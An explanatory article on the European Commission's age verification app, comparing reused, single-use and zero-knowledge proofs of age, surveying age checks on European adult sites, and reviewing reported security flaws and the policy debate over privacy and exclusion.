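The European Commission's app starts with an identity check and doesn't estimate ages. Two contractors, Scytáles and T-Systems, developed it as open-source code that countries can offer as a separate app or build into a national wallet, according to Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission's white label age verification app* (2026). Each country can choose to support age limits of 15, 16 or 18. The Commission's documents describe the process roughly as follows:

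1. **Enrolment.** The user proves their identity to an issuer that their country has approved. Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) gives banks, post offices and digital ID providers as examples. The user can log in with a national electronic ID, go to a counter, or scan the chip in a passport and take a video selfie for comparison with the passport photo.
2. **Issue.** The issuer works out whether the user is over the limit and sends signed proofs of age to the phone. The recommended batch is 30 proofs, valid for at most three months. Each one says only that its holder is over the limit, without a name or birth date.
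3. **Request.** A website asks for a proof and includes a fresh random number. The app shows the user which site is asking and what it wants, and the user approves with a PIN, a fingerprint or their face.
4. **Presentation.** The app sends an answer that incorporates the random number, so a thief who recorded the answer couldn't use it again elsewhere.
5. **The site's check.** The site confirms that the proof comes from an issuer on a list that the Commission publishes and signs. It can keep a copy of the list and never has to contact the issuer.

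The site checks the proof by itself, so the issuer doesn't learn which site the user visited, as the vendor does in an ordinary document check. But issuers can't cancel individual proofs unless a country adds a system for it. If criminals stole an issuer's signing key, forged proofs could circulate for up to three months. The Commission accepts this risk because a proof of age can't be used to empty a bank account or sign a contract.

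### One user and two sites

The signature on a proof can itself identify the user. Suppose Marta, who is 30, visits a pornography site on Monday and a betting site on Tuesday. Both sites check whether she is over 18, and she gives neither her name.

In the simplest system, the issuer signs one proof and Marta's phone shows it to every site. The signature is a long string of characters that practically no other proof shares. If the two sites compare their records, they can tell from the matching string that the same person visited both. The issuer knows whose proof it was and could tell them her name.

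The issuer can avoid this by signing 30 separate proofs of the same fact. The phone shows one to the pornography site, deletes it, and shows another to the betting site. The two strings have nothing in common, so the sites can't match them. The designers also had to remove less obvious links. If every proof in Marta's batch carried the same unusual time of issue, or relied on the same key in her phone, the sites could match those instead. The issuer could still identify Marta if it had kept a copy of each signature next to her name and the pornography site sent it the string from Monday.

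A zero-knowledge proof removes the string that they would need to match. The phone still holds a signature *σ* from the issuer, but it doesn't show *σ* to anyone. It proves this statement instead:

there is a *σ* for which Verify(*pk*, "over 18", *σ*) = true

Here *pk* is the issuer's public key, which anyone may know, and Verify is the ordinary procedure for checking a signature, which is a long series of calculations. Roughly speaking, the phone carries out these calculations, disguises the intermediate values with random numbers, and then answers unpredictable questions about the disguised values. A phone without a valid signature would almost certainly give inconsistent answers. In a textbook scheme where a cheating phone has a one-in-two chance of passing each question, its chance of passing 40 is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. The phone uses new random numbers each time, so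 Marta's two proofs look unrelated, even to an issuer that kept every signature it made.

| | One reused proof | Single-use proofs | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography site receives | Signature *σ* | Signature *σ*₁ | A fresh proof |
| Betting site receives | Signature *σ* again | Signature *σ*₂ | Another fresh proof |
| The two sites compare records | They find a match | No match | No match |
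| A site and the issuer compare records | They find Marta | They find Marta if the issuer kept copies | No match |

Single-use proofs also run out. A batch of 30 covers one check every three days for three months. If Marta needed a proof every day, she would have to enrol again after a month, which in some countries would mean rescanning her passport. If the app reused an old proof when the batch was empty, sites could link her visits. With zero-knowledge proofs, the phone can produce a fresh proof each time from a signature it already has.

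The cryptography is fairly new, and a flaw could let a phone prove a false claim. The Commission chose a published scheme called Longfellow, which the security firm Trail of Bits and others have reviewed. If somebody finds a serious flaw, countries can switch to single-use proofs, which protect privacy less, while developers repair it.

### Which version countries use

The digital rights network EDRi objected in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* that an earlier specification said apps "SHOULD" support zero-knowledge proofs, which left developers free not to. Since August 2026, the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* has made zero-knowledge proofs the mandatory way to present a proof of age, with single-use proofs as the fallback. Sites must accept both, so people whose phones can't produce a zero-knowledge proof can still get in.

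In April, zero-knowledge proofs were ready for Android but not for iPhones, so iPhone users would have received batches instead. There appears to be no public count of how many checks now use batches.

Denmark released its national wallet, AltID, in June 2026. AltID uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that someone is over a given age, according to Biometric Update's *Denmark launches AltID digital wallet for proof of age, identity*. France has tested an app called France Identité. The app's own developers reported that a first test in real conditions produced no tracking warnings, according to Biometric Update's *France Identité app launches sandbox for iOS*.

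The November edition of the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* added instructions for testing the Danish and French versions. It still lists both countries as pilots, along with Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland. In *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026), the Commission aimed to make the app available to citizens by the end of the year. Biometric Update's *EU updates age verification blueprint app amid debate on social media restrictions* reported in October 2025 that Estonia and Belgium were resisting adoption.

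### What adult sites offered instead

Pornography sites have the strongest reason to use unlinkable proofs, because a record of someone's visits could deeply embarrass or endanger them. In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) studied which age checks these sites use in Europe. They took the 100 most visited adult sites in each of four countries in November 2025, then removed duplicates, dating services, marketplaces and sites that only link to others. They opened each of the remaining 154 sites through a connection in each country and recorded the vendors, the methods and any promises of anonymity. Two researchers classified the findings, and a third settled disagreements.

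| Country | Sites with an age check, of 154 | Face age estimation | Identity document | National electronic ID | Promised "double anonymity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 69 | 60 | 14 | 0 | 40 |
| France | 38 | 36 | 5 | 0 | 29 |
| Germany | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Italy | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

"Double anonymity" means the vendor can't tell which content the user wants to see and the site can't tell who the user is. Counting each site once for every country where it checked ages, 76 of 118 (64%) promised this. The French and Italian authorities require at least one such option, yet nine of the French sites with a check didn't appear to offer one. Lavermicocca and colleagues found that users mostly can't verify the promise, because it depends on software and data handling they can't see.

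The researchers cite earlier audits that give reasons for doubt. At least one system on European pornography sites sent selfie videos to outside servers, and some vendors had the same corporate owners as pornography sites. Two companies with the same owner could combine the name from one with the viewing history from the other, even if their systems were separate on paper. Other audits found advertising identifiers and third-party trackers in the software of vendors that promoted their privacy.

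Eight of the 15 vendors in the study also offered verification through an account. An account is convenient, but like Marta's reused proof, it lets the vendor recognise the same customer on every visit. Four French sites offered a more private method, a ticket that people buy in a shop after showing an identity document. The researchers checked the shops that the vendors had listed but found none that sold the tickets.

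None of the sites accepted a national electronic ID. The researchers suggest that such systems tie a visit too closely to a real identity. An app that proves age without revealing identity could avoid this problem. But the survey took place before any country had released an app based on the EU design, so it can't show whether pornography sites or their users will adopt one.

### What the proof leaves exposed

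Zero-knowledge proofs protect the user's privacy after enrolment, but during enrolment the issuer may still see a name, a birth date and a passport photo. The European Commission tells issuers to discard document images as soon as they have issued the proofs and to keep only limited, pseudonymous logs. The app can't enforce this, because the images would be on the issuer's servers.

The Commission's plans for passport scans show how hard it is to keep enrolment on the phone. In the April demonstration, the app compared the passport photo and the selfie on the device and sent nothing to an outside server. By August, the Commission was telling countries not to use that version with the public, because its results were too easy to manipulate. It told them to use a national electronic ID instead, or to add a server that checks the document and the face. The EU code doesn't include a face-matching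 service, so a country that wants passport enrolment has to obtain one, and may well hire the kind of company that already checks documents for websites.

Kolas argues that even zero-knowledge proofs leave hackers a valuable target earlier in the process, and the theft from IDScan shows how much a store of scanned documents can expose. The size of this risk depends on the issuer. A bank that confirms a customer's age from its existing records doesn't need to collect another document. Danes enrol in AltID with MitID, Denmark's existing electronic ID, and scan a passport only if they also want a photo ID in the app. A new contractor that handles passport scans for an entire country could build up a large collection unless it deletes each scan immediately. The three-month limit adds to the risk because a regular user has to enrol at least four times a year.

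#### Devices and network addresses

Every website also receives the visitor's network address, whether or not it checks age. If Marta visits both sites from home on the same evening, they can compare addresses and guess that the same household made both visits. If she also enrolled from home, the issuer has that address next to her name. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't hide any of this. Cookies, browser characteristics and a shared email address can also link visits. The Commission tells sites not to put trackers on age-check pages and tells app developers to keep stable identifiers out of their usage data, but the cryptography doesn't enforce these rules.

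A proof can also reveal where its holder lives, because with the single-use fallback a site learns which issuer signed it, and the issuer usually identifies the country. *AltID (Denmark)*, an undated page by the identity company Trinsic, puts the number of AltID users at 281,390. A site that received a Danish fallback proof would therefore know that the visitor was one of about 281,000 people. Combining that with a network address in a small town might narrow the search considerably, though the proof alone wouldn't identify anyone.

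#### Requests for more than age

Any website can ask the EU app for a proof of age, whether or not it needs one. The Commission decided against a register of approved sites to make the system easy to adopt. It reasons that a dishonest site would get only a single anonymous answer. This argument is convincing for an app that holds only a proof of age.

Wallets can hold more than a proof of age. AltID can also store a photo ID, according to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *AltID*, and the agency plans to add other credentials. A site could ask for the photo ID, and a user accustomed to approving age requests might approve that too. Denmark makes this harder for foreign companies. According to Trinsic's page, anyone can request the age proof without registering, but requesting identity data requires a Danish legal entity. A site can also bypass the wallet by asking for a name and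 phone number in its own sign-up form.

### Flaws in the 2026 versions

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced on 15 April 2026 that the app was "technically ready", according to Duball's *European Commission's age verification app 'technically ready,' rollout to come*. The security consultant Paul Moore examined the public code and found that the app stored photos and biometric data unencrypted on the phone, according to TechRadar's *The EU's age verification app has a privacy problem* (2026). He also reported that someone holding the phone could bypass the PIN limits and switch off the biometric lock. A French hacker, Baptiste Robert, confirmed Moore's findings. heise online's *EU age verification app* reports that the Commission said the two men had tested an outdated demo, which they denied.

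The Commission then said it had taken "immediate steps" and was updating the app. Its spokesperson said it had published the code so that developers could test and improve it, according to RTÉ's *EU updates age-check app after vulnerabilities found*. The public couldn't download the app yet, so the flaws don't appear to have exposed any ordinary user's passport photo. After release, they could have let a thief or a malicious program copy the photos from a phone. Moore warned of a "massive data leak", but attackers would have had to break into phones one by one, whereas the intruder at IDScan could copy millions of documents from a single company.

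Moore reported that he could bypass the updated version too. TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* (2026) describes two more methods he showed in July. One imitated the app but skipped its document check, and the other passed a website's request to a phone elsewhere, which returned a genuine proof of age. Neither revealed anyone's personal data. The Commission replied that it also relied on parents, and that the app was meant to stop children from coming across inappropriate content by accident.

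The August specification requires issuers to confirm that an app is genuine before sending it any proofs. In the default procedure, the phone must also be close to the browser requesting the proof, which the Commission says defeats remote relays. Moore had predicted that both of his methods would still work despite every planned protection. No public test of the revised version appears to have settled who is right.

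### Whether any design is enough

Most critics of the app accept that it reveals less than a passport upload. Their deeper objection is that age checks will become far more common if they are easy and seem harmless. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a Kids Act that would ban children under 13 from social media and require parental supervision of accounts until 15. Reuters reported that it would cover 450 million people. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) adds that the act would extend age checks to app stores, games and AI services. People who now read or play without an age check would have to enrol with an issuer first.

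EFF argues that zero-knowledge proofs can't fulfil their promise at this scale without regulation and limits on aggressive requests for verification. This concern is close to Koops's idea of function creep. Once almost every adult has a wallet and almost every site can query it, a government could switch from checking people's age to checking their identity without building much more. No EU country appears to have made that change to the age app.

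Moore expects that teenagers will easily get round an anonymous check, and that lawmakers will then conclude that people have to prove who they are. The Commission's response so far only partly fits his prediction. It now requires more evidence about the app and a stronger identity check at enrolment. But it has refused to scan users' faces at every visit because it considers this a disproportionate invasion of privacy, even though it would stop adults from lending their proofs to children.

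Supporters answer that the realistic alternative is worse, because without a common app, websites that have to check ages will use commercial vendors, as the adult sites did, and each vendor may collect faces or documents. Von der Leyen said that with the app available, platforms had "no more excuses". EU guidelines give this argument some support because, as Lueks and colleagues explain, a platform is supposed to choose the least intrusive of similarly effective methods. A site would find it harder to justify demanding a passport upload once its visitors could send an anonymous proof. This is a good argument for using the app on sites that must check ages anyway, but it doesn't establish that games or app stores should be checking them.

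The app can also shut people out. EFF is particularly worried about refugees, homeless people and others without official papers, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Releases The Second Version of The Digital Age Verification Blueprint*. Denmark's app, for example, is open only to people aged 13 or over who have MitID and a Danish personal number, as Identity Week's *Denmark launches official digital identity wallet AltID* reports. An adult who has recently arrived in the country may therefore be unable to prove their age.

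The Commission has tried to limit exclusion by allowing several ways to enrol and by supporting older phones without secure hardware. These measures help people who have a document but lack a recent phone or an electronic ID. They do much less for people with no document, because a bank or post office clerk still needs some evidence of their age. In Denmark, people will still need AltID for any site that accepts no other proof, although the government says using it will remain voluntary. Face age estimation is the most practical alternative for adults without papers who look well over the age limit, and if it runs on their own phones, the site doesn't have to collect images of their faces.
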